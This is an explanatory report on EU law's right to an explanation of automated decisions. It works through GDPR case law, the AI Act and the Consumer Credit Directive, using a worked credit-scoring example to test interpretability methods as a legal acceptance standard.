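# Using the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" as an acceptance test for explanations of learned models

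## What the law asks for and what interpretability methods produce

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018 across the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and it also covers firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union. Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. When a bank scores a loan applicant, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller.

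The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which it defines as decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawyers have argued over the quoted phrase for years. It also matters to people who build and study AI models, because it looks like a standard that the output of an interpretability method (a technique for finding out how a model arrives at its results) could pass or fail. Whether it can serve as such a test depends on what the law requires, what the methods produce, and what we should expect of a test.

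### Four articles and a recital

The relevant articles are in Chapter III of the GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*. Article 13 requires a controller that collects data directly from a person to disclose, at that time, any automated decision-making, give meaningful information about its logic and explain what it could mean for the person. Article 14 imposes the same duty when the data comes from another source, such as a credit bureau, usually with a deadline of one month. Article 15 lets the person request this information and a copy of the data. Article 22 allows automated decisions only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists safeguards that such decisions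 should have, including a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

A recital helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the GDPR mentions explanation explicitly only in this recital, and that scholars have split over whether the regulation gives people a full right to an explanation or just a narrow right to be informed. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, supported a right to explanation in February 2025, when it read Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) as a right to have "the procedure and principles actually applied" explained.

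The same judgment requires the explanation to cover both the functioning of the mechanism and its result, a distinction this report uses throughout. A system-level explanation describes how a decision system works for everyone the controller applies it to. A decision-level explanation describes why the system produced a particular result for one person. A bank's leaflet listing the factors its model takes into account is system-level, while a letter telling an applicant which entries in the file led to the rejection is decision-level. Computer scientists usually call these "global" and "local" explanations, as *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) does.

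Articles 13, 14 and 15 describe the information in nearly identical words, so the wording alone does not show which level each requires, but the timing helps. A bank that has just received an application form has not decided anything yet, so a notice under Article 13 can only describe the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly takes Articles 13 and 14 to concern the system's general logic. A request under Article 15 can come after a refusal, when there is a result to explain.

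In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, but an early Council draft appears to have removed that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the GDPR amendments as proposals, so for now controllers have to meet the 2016 wording.

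### A rule that nobody wrote

"The logic involved" in a hand-written credit rule is easy to find. A manager writes a memo saying that two missed payments mean a refusal, a programmer codes the rule, and the bank can look up the memo if anyone asks.

The developers of a learned model choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers (parameters) and collect past examples, such as the records of some thousands of borrowers and whether each one repaid. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the model's outputs closer to what happened. If f is the model, θ its parameters, xᵢ the data on past borrower i and yᵢ whether that borrower repaid, training adjusts θ to make the average error between f(xᵢ; θ) and yᵢ small.

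Developers choose the data, the form of the calculation and the measure of error, but not the rule that comes out. If the model has only a few parameters, somebody can read the rule from them afterwards. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, and a complete printout of them would describe the calculation exactly, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Such a model follows a definite procedure, but the controller has no reasons on file to look up, so somebody has to reconstruct them. Small models can need explaining too. State and colleagues note that even a model that specialists class as interpretable can be too complex for a lay reader to follow unaided.

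### The loan model

It helps to have a case small enough to check by hand. A lender trains a model on two facts about each applicant, the number of missed payments, m, and the number of address changes, a. Training has produced this rule:

score = 70 − 10m − 5a, less a further 10 if m ≥ 1 and a ≥ 2

The lender approves loans at a score of 60 or more. For small values of m and a the scores are as follows.

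| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| m = 1 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| m = 2 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The applicant has one missed payment and two address changes. The score starts at 70 and drops by 10 points for the missed payment, 10 for the two address changes and another 10 for having both on file. That leaves 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

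Those last 10 points are the only awkward part of the rule. The second address change lowers the score by 5 points (from 65 to 60) for somebody with a clean payment record, but by 15 (from 55 to 40) for somebody with one missed payment. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the address change depends on the payment record. The training procedure picked it up from the records of past borrowers; nobody at the lender decided to include it. A real model can contain many interactions that no one has looked for. In the loan model, the whole rule is on paper, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

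### What the methods produce

With a model whose rule is not on paper, developers turn to interpretability methods, and the outputs differ a good deal in kind.

A scorecard is a table that assigns points for each fact about an applicant, and anyone can add up the points. Sometimes the scorecard is the rule the lender uses to decide. In other cases it is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one and used to describe it.

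A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one output, compared with a baseline such as the average applicant. In SHAP, which State and colleagues tried out on legal experts, each input gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Averaging these numbers over many people turns an account of one decision into an account of the system.

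A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have led to a different result. For example, if the applicant above had missed no payments, the score would have been 60 and the lender would have approved the loan. The explanation does not describe how the model calculates the score from the inputs.

Scorecards that imitate the model, SHAP-type attributions and counterfactuals can all be computed from the model's inputs and outputs alone. A model-internal explanation describes the model in terms of its own parts. In a neural network, these may be single units, learned features (patterns of activity that track something recognisable, such as signs of money trouble in a bank statement) or circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out one step of the calculation). Researchers find these parts by measuring and altering what happens inside the model, which requires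 access that people outside the controller seldom have.

Language models, which are trained to continue text and underlie today's chatbots, can produce stated reasons without any special technique. A lender that uses one to assess applications can ask it why it recommended a refusal. The answer will usually be fluent and easy to read, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match the calculation behind the recommendation.

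### What an acceptance test needs

An acceptance test is a set of stated criteria, each with a way to check it, for judging whether an output is good enough for its purpose. In engineering, a buyer runs one before signing for a delivery.

An acceptance test needs determinate criteria. "The explanation must be clear" is not determinate, because two honest people can disagree about whether an explanation meets it and have no way to settle who is wrong. "The explanation names every input that the model used" is much better. The GDPR appears rather vague on this point. State and colleagues observe that neither the regulation nor the guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on it, specify the content or form of an explanation. Controllers therefore have a broad standard to meet rather than the procedure they might have wanted.

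Someone must also be able to gather the evidence. Checking that an explanation names every input is easy for the lender, which has the model, but nearly impossible for an applicant who has only a letter. The law partly addresses this imbalance. Article 5(2), in the official text published by UODO, the Polish data protection authority, requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, which include transparency. National supervisory authorities can also demand from a controller any information they need for their work.

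Different assessors should also reach the same verdict on the same explanation. The only evidence from lawyers is one small study, and it is not very encouraging. State and colleagues presented legal experts with several explanations of an automated credit decision and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short on information, their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. The study was meant to draw out what experts expect, not to measure how often they agree, and it took place while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, well before the Court's 2025 judgment. It would be rash to conclude that lawyers could never agree, but the standard did not lead these specialists to a clear verdict.

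Finally, the test should produce few errors in either direction. A wrong pass lets through an inadequate explanation, leaving the person to contest the decision using a bad account of it. A wrong failure rejects a sound explanation, so the controller pays for unnecessary work or abandons a method that was fine. If 20 out of 100 explanations are faulty, an assessor who passes everything makes 20 wrong passes, and one who fails everything makes 80 wrong failures. Assessors who all followed the same one of these policies would agree perfectly, so agreement between assessors does not show that their verdicts are correct.

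### Lawful, true and helpful

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is lawful, that it is true of the model, or that it helps its reader. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. Courts and supervisory authorities decide whether an explanation is lawful. Researchers run experiments on the model to test whether the explanation is true of it, which they call faithfulness. Finding out whether the explanation helps requires testing it with readers.

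The loan model shows that an explanation can be true or helpful without being both, and can be both without complying with the law. Suppose the lender writes that each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points and each address change lowers it by 5. This is false, since the applicant would calculate a score of 50 when the real score is 40. But it still helps the applicant, who would rightly conclude that a clean payment record would have raised the score to 60 and secured the loan. Suppose instead that the lender sends the complete rule in symbols, including the extra condition. This explanation is true but doesn't help an applicant who can't read algebra. Finally, suppose the lender sends an accurate letter in plain words five months after the applicant asked for it. The letter is true and helpful, but sending it so late breaks the law, because Article 12 allows controllers one month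 to respond, or three where requests are complex or numerous.

The legal question includes parts of the other two. The words "actually applied" make truth part of the standard, and Article 12 makes the reader's understanding part of it by requiring controllers to use an intelligible form and plain language. It is harder to say how true and how helpful a court would require an explanation to be. These requirements apply only if the controller owes an explanation, so a lender that owes none does not breach the duty by sending a poor one.

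## Deciding whether the duty to explain applies

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR attach the duty to explain to automated decisions as Article 22(1) defines them, so a firm that scores people does not owe all of them an explanation. Anyone judging an explanation must first establish that such a decision took place. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. These conditions matter only if the processing involves personal data, because the GDPR covers no other kind.

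### From personal data to a significant effect

Missed payments and address changes are personal data once the lender can link them to an applicant. Whether data is personal is mainly in doubt when a firm holds coded records without names. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Court ruled in September 2025 that such data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". The same file can therefore be personal data for a company that can identify the people in it, but not for one that has no reasonable way to identify them. A lender that writes to an applicant by name can plainly identify that applicant.

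The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating somebody's creditworthiness as a probability. In the loan model, the lender calculates the score of 40 and refuses the loan in one process, so it makes no difference which step we call the decision, but it would matter a great deal if one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

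Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing depends on human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Explaining automated decision-making*, require that involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". An employee who signs whatever the model proposes therefore does not take the decision out of Article 22. The phrase does not specify how much involvement is enough. A controller relying on human review would do well to keep records showing that reviewers saw the file, had the time and authority to depart from the model, and sometimes did.

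A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The sums need not be large. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, according to Rijo.

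Controllers have a reason beyond the work of writing explanations to argue that they fall outside these conditions. The CJEU treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A lender that accepts that it makes automated decisions must therefore also show that a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent permits them, however good its explanations are.

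### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other firms information on people's creditworthiness. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to predict how likely the person is to repay. A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the prospective lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

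OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that if only the bank makes a decision, no one would be both obliged and able to explain the score. SCHUFA would not be obliged to, and the bank might be, but it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the automated decision.

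On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court found the concept of a decision wide enough to include a score. The processing was automated because SCHUFA produced the score by profiling. The effect was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

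At the second step, the Court looked for automation in how the agency produced the score, not in how the bank used it. The agency therefore remains within Article 22 even if a loan officer at the bank signs the refusals, so long as the bank still draws strongly on the score.

The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly" and no method for arriving at one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observes that the Court relied here on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts. Suppose that 200 applicants score below a bank's cut-off in a year and the bank refuses 196 of them, or 98 per cent. "Almost all" seems a fair description. If loan officers read the files and lend to 80 of the 200, the refusal rate is 60 per cent and the score looks more like one consideration among several. The duty begins somewhere between these two rates. Even 98 per cent is not conclusive, since careful officers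 might have refused the same people without seeing the score. An assessor would want to know what the officers read and in what order, as well as how often they agreed with the score.

After the ruling, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which still had to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, as the law firm Michalsons notes. German law regulated the use of scores, but the court doubted that this was enough to authorise their creation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave further judgments on SCHUFA in 2026.

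Decisions split between companies also leave people unsure whom to ask. *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (Thornhill, Contestability, 2026) describes an Italian example. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian post office, applied through a portal for a loan from Deutsche Bank. According to the bank, applicants received only the outcome, through Poste, and none of the credit analysis. On 7 October 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of the applicant's data. The authority did not find that any decision was automated, and it did not discuss Article 15 or Article 22. The case is still relevant because an applicant who knows only the intermediary will send the request to a company that did not make the decision.

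### A mere possibility of harm

The SCHUFA judgment arose from an actual refusal. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since dealt with a request for information where nobody had established that a refusal took place. A consumer made the request to a credit agency under Article 15 in April 2021. The data protection authority decided in January 2022 that the agency should have explained its logic, and a lower court agreed in November 2025. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up the consumer's score on 14 April 2019, and that a poor score could lead automatically to a refusal to let a customer pay by instalments or on invoice. It made no finding about what the company decided in this consumer's case. It considered it enough that the score was a decisive factor in how such companies dealt with their customers.

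The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment on 11 June 2026. It held that Article 15(1)(h), the provision on the logic involved, gives a right to information about a score that underlies a concrete decision, and that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. It had already rejected the wider view in December 2025. Without findings on an actual decision, a court cannot assess whether the score strongly influenced the mail-order company or whether the result significantly affected the consumer. The judges set the judgment aside because the lower court had not examined whether there had been an automated decision, and they left that question open. More than five years after the request, it was still unclear whether the agency owed an explanation.

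This reading makes it much easier to tell when the duty applies, but it is hard on the person asking. People often use Article 15 to find out whether an automated decision took place. The agency may not know what the shop did with the score, and the shop does not know how the agency calculated it. Someone with no refusal letter may therefore have trouble proving that there was an automated decision, which the right depends on. Courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow the Austrian ruling, and the CJEU could still take a different view.

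The GDPR's text gives some support for a wider duty. Articles 13, 14 and 15 each refer to automated decisions under Article 22 and then require meaningful information about the logic "at least in those cases". The words "at least" suggest a minimum, so the duty might extend to some profiling that does not end in an automated decision, such as when a bank sorts its customers into risk groups but leaves every decision to its staff. Articles 13 and 14 slightly strengthen this argument because they describe the information they list as necessary for fair and transparent processing, and a customer may need to know about the risk groups for the processing to be fair.

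The SCHUFA judgment weakens this argument. The CJEU worried that OQ would have no right to obtain information about SCHUFA's logic from SCHUFA if the score did not count as a decision. That gap would not have existed if the duty already covered ordinary profiling. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof says more directly that the right under Article 15(1)(h) requires an automated decision. The words "at least" give a controller good reason to explain more than it must, but they are a weak basis for failing a controller that has made no automated decision.

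### Two laws with wider triggers

The EU has since created two other rights to an explanation, and neither requires the decision to be based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using the system) bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. It entitles the consumer to an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision.

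| | What triggers the duty | Does a human decision-maker end it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | An automated decision | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | No | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before 2 December 2027 |
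| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing of personal data | No | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |

The date given for the Directive comes from the adopted text. A directive works through national legislation, so a lender has to look up the law of the member state concerned.

Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* made 2 August 2026 the general starting date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate text from the one on the GDPR, to delay parts of the Act. Rijo reports that the institutions adopted it on 8 July 2026, after Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead of the Commission's plan to wait for technical standards. It entered into force on 27 July. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and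 those for high-risk systems covered by product safety law to 2 August 2028.

The amendment does not postpone Article 86. The delay covers three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the deployers' guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The law firm Steptoe confirms that dates the amendment does not specifically address are unchanged. Formally, then, people have had this right since August.

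The right under Article 86 may have almost no practical effect for now, because the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, these provisions mean that a hiring system in use today does not yet give anyone a right under Article 86. A claimant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 expressly if they had wanted to, so a court may have to decide.

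The laws also overlap, and Article 86(3) limits the Article 86 right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, argues that after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the GDPR already provides most of what Article 86 does, so Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure. He sees no significant difference in scope, since nearly every AI decision about a person involves personal data. That seems to give too little weight to the word "solely" in the GDPR. When a human really does decide with a model's help, the GDPR right does not apply, but Article 86 still can. For credit, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats Article 18(8) of the Directive as the central provision and Article 86 as inapplicable.

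### What became of the changes to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus's amendments to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22(1) to state when a decision may rest solely on automated processing, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such a decision. EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

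The member states appear to have accepted only the second idea. A compromise text of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to restore the right not to be subject to such decisions while keeping the clarification about contracts. The governments settled their common position only in October, so the wording may have changed after May. The United Kingdom has already gone further. Rijo notes that since 5 February 2026 British law has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve special categories of data such as health.

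Both versions keep the three conditions from the SCHUFA judgment and differ over when an automated decision is lawful, so the outcome of this dispute should have limited effect on the duty to explain. The proposals on access requests could have more effect. The May text would let a controller charge for a request or refuse it if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as asking only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. It would also relax the duty to inform people under Article 13 in simple, low-risk relationships, but not for controllers that make automated decisions.

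### Three cases

In the loan model example, the lender's software calculates the applicant's score of 40 and sends a refusal. The lender owes the applicant an explanation under the GDPR because the inputs are personal data, the refusal is a decision, nobody reviewed it, and Recital 71 names this situation. If the lender had bought the score from an agency and followed it almost every time, the applicant could have asked the agency for an explanation as well. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender would owe an explanation even if a loan officer had considered the file carefully.

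Suppose an agency calculates the same score of 40 for somebody who is not looking for credit. A shop retrieves the score but never uses it, because the customer pays by card. On the Austrian reading, the agency does not have to explain its logic, because the score has not contributed to any decision. The customer can still ask for their personal data, including the score, and correct a wrong address. But they could not require the agency to tell them that their second address change lowered the score by 15 points. If the shop had refused to let them pay on invoice because of the score, the agency would probably have to explain its logic, even though the calculation would be the same.

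Whether the duty applies to a recruiter who uses a ranking model depends on what the recruiter does. Suppose a model ranks 200 candidates, and the recruiter invites the top ten to interview without opening the other files. The ranking decided the outcome for the remaining 190. The recruiter's involvement looks very much like a token review, so the GDPR duty probably applies. Another recruiter reads all 200 applications, consults the ranking as a second opinion and regularly invites people from far down the list. Here the GDPR duty probably does not apply, though Article 86 may cover the decision once the high-risk rules take effect. Both recruiters could truthfully write "a member of our staff made the decision" in a rejection letter, so an assessor should not rely on that sentence.

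### Explanations with no decision behind them

Much interpretability research does not meet the first of these conditions. Suppose researchers feed invented sentences to a general-purpose language model and find a learned feature that responds to signs of money trouble. The sentences describe no real person, and the model has made no decision. Other researchers can test whether the finding is true, but Article 15 cannot serve as a test of it, because there is no data subject to whom anyone owes an explanation. A bank's internal study of how its model would have scored past borrowers is harder to classify because it may well use personal data, but it still involves no new decision about those borrowers.

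If a lender uses the language model to refuse loans automatically, however, it owes the applicant an explanation of the refusal, and the finding about money trouble may become part of the evidence for that explanation. The new use creates this duty, even though the method and the model are unchanged. A laboratory can apply the legal standard to research that has no such use, but its verdict would have no legal force, and no authority would correct it.

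## Deriving the criteria from the articles and the Court's judgment

Once an assessor has established that a controller owes an explanation, they need to know what it must contain. The GDPR offers little guidance beyond the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed for years over whether the phrase covers only the system or also the individual decision. If a system-level explanation is enough, the lender in the loan model can send every applicant the same leaflet, and the applicant who scored 40 has no right to learn why.

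### The case for explaining only the system

In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman told a technical audience that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". A year later, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it would give people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They classified explanations by whether they cover the system or a specific decision, and by whether they are given before or after the decision. They argued that an explanation given beforehand can only describe the system.

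Wachter and colleagues looked for a right to an explanation of individual decisions in each part of the GDPR that might contain one. Article 22(3) does not include an explanation in its list of safeguards, and only Recital 71, which is not binding, mentions one. They thought the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding article, the Council preferred a recital, and the final text followed the Council. They did not find the right in Articles 13 and 14 either, because controllers normally have to send the notices those articles require before they make any decision.

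Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues, since a person can ask for access at any time, including after a refusal. They conceded that the wording alone could not rule out a decision-level explanation, but gave several reasons to doubt that Article 15 requires one. Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same words, which should mean the same thing in each. All three mention the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests consequences that have not yet happened, and the German version refers to consequences that the controller intends. The legislators could have repeated Recital 71's phrase about "the decision reached" if they had wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions. Finally, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, already gave people a right to know the logic involved, and most member states had taken this to mean the general functioning of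 the system.

### The case for explaining the decision as well

Later in 2017 Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected that this argument ignored the word "meaningful". The 1995 Directive had required only "knowledge of the logic involved", so the legislators presumably had a reason for adding the word. Selbst and Powles took it to mean meaningful to the person who receives the information, who probably has no technical training. As a practical test, they proposed that the information must at least enable that person to use their rights. For example, someone whose application fails should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim.

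They also argued that a proper explanation of a system must explain its decisions. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a person who has a complete explanation of the system and their own data can work out the result. In the loan model, an applicant with the full table of scores can find the cell for one missed payment and two address changes and read off 40. It would make no difference whether the lender published the table before or after the person applied.

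The argument works less well for the explanations that controllers are likely to give. Selbst and Powles did not claim that the GDPR requires a complete explanation, and few lenders would want to publish one. Suppose the lender's leaflet says that a missed payment usually lowers the score by twice as many points as an address change. This is true unless the extra 10-point deduction applies. But the applicant who scored 40 would have gained 20 points from a clean payment record or 20 from never having moved, so the two facts mattered equally for this person. Selbst and Powles recognised that a typical person learns a good deal from a statement about average importance, while an outlier learns nothing. Since each individual holds the right, they thought the outlier had not received meaningful information.

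No applicant could work through a complete explanation of a large neural network either. So in practice, a person who wants to know why a complex model rejected their application needs somebody to explain that particular decision.

The identical wording of the three articles supports Wachter and colleagues less than they supposed. It is good evidence that "the logic involved" has the same meaning throughout, but a duty with one meaning can require different information at different times. A duty to tell customers their account balance means the same in January and June, although the balance changes. A lender that receives an Article 15 request after a refusal knows something about the result that it did not know when it sent the Article 13 notice. Selbst and Powles made the related objection that the timing of Articles 13 and 14 was the main reason for limiting them to information about the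 system, so it makes little sense to carry the limit over to Article 15, where the timing is different. The "envisaged consequences" do not have to precede the decision either, because a refusal can have effects that still lie ahead, such as a worse interest rate from the next lender.

Still, the wording does not prove that Article 15 goes further than Articles 13 and 14. In draft guidelines published while Selbst and Powles's paper was in press, the Article 29 Working Party read Article 15 as implying "a more general form of oversight" rather than a right to have a particular decision explained. Selbst and Powles reported this in a footnote and replied that the two could not be separated so easily.

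Other lawyers doubted that establishing a right to explanation would achieve much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned that the explanations computer scientists had developed might not provide the "meaningful information" the law requires. According to the Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, they still saw some legal grounds for explaining specific decisions, and thought explanations centred on the person were more likely to lead to a remedy than explanations centred on the model.

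### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment was carried out by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had.

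The company had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

The phrase is hard to use even where it is true. If the lender in the loan model wrote that it gave payment history and address history equal weight, the applicant could take this to mean that one missed payment lowers the score as much as one address change, which is false. The applicant could also take it to mean that a clean record on either would have added the same number of points, which is true in this case because each would have added 20. The applicant could not work out a score of 40 from either reading.

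More seriously, the score that the company disclosed showed CK to have very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The calculation that the company described to her was apparently not the one that led to the refusal.

The 2019 decision became final, but the company gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had done enough. CK challenged this before the Administrative Court of Vienna, which now had to state exactly what the company must hand over, and appointed an expert to help. The expert thought CK should receive at least:

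- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For the applicant in the loan model, the explanation would include the one missed payment and two address changes, the rule in symbols, the three deductions of 10 points, and a note that the extra deduction is the same for two address changes as for three.

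The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was true, so the company would have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Advocate General's opinion gives a fuller version of the proposal, with at least 25 comparable cases that had not been anonymised. A formula that reproduces 25 other people's scores is probably the one the company uses, unless none of the 25 triggers an unusual part of the rule. The drawback is that CK would also receive 25 other people's personal data. But the Vienna court feared that without some check the right would be useless, because a controller could give false information. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" information had to include.

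### The Advocate General's causal link

An Advocate General gives the Court of Justice a reasoned opinion, which the Court is free to reject, before it rules. In the SCHUFA case, Advocate General Pikamäe had already written that controllers must give sufficiently detailed explanations of how they calculate a score "and the reasons for a certain result". The Court did not address this point in its 2023 judgment because the case was about whether a score could be a decision.

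Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, agreed with Pikamäe in essence and adopted the functional reading of "meaningful", citing Selbst and Powles. On this view the controller should describe its method, the criteria it used and how it weighted them, so that the person can understand the result and use the rights in Article 22. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, which people without technical knowledge could not understand. It may disclose it voluntarily if it adds an explanation that they can follow.

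Richard de la Tour also thought that the person must be able to check the explanation by seeing whether there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. In the loan model, a letter that left out the extra 10-point deduction would fail this check, because the applicant would calculate a score of 50 and see that the real one was 40. CK could have noticed the inconsistency without calculating anything, since a very good score does not normally lead to a refusal.

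Before the judgment, the research programme AlgoSoc (2024) published a commentary that identified a tension in the Advocate General's opinion. An explanation short and plain enough for a lay reader may leave out the details the reader needs to verify the result. The Advocate General had suggested anonymised examples of similar cases as an aid, but AlgoSoc pointed out that these may not let people verify the result in their own case. It expected that a strict standard of verifiability could push controllers towards simpler models for important decisions.

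### What the Court decided

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice began by comparing the language versions of "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in some versions and to "relevant" or "significant" in others, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use terms for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles". In paragraph 43, the Court concluded that the phrase covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data automatically to obtain a specific result.

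In paragraph 46, the Court addressed the identical wording of the three articles and said that the right of access in Article 15 "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues had also treated the articles as a unit, and inferred that a request under Article 15 could yield no more information than an advance notice does. The Court did not draw that conclusion. In paragraph 50 it added the requirements of Article 12, so the information must come in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

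The Court of Justice then settled the question by looking at the purpose of the right to this information. According to paragraph 55, the right exists mainly so that people can effectively express their view on an automated decision and contest it. The Court added in paragraph 56 that the rights to do so would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57 it therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the functioning of the mechanism and its result. It relied partly on Recital 71 to interpret the binding Article 15.

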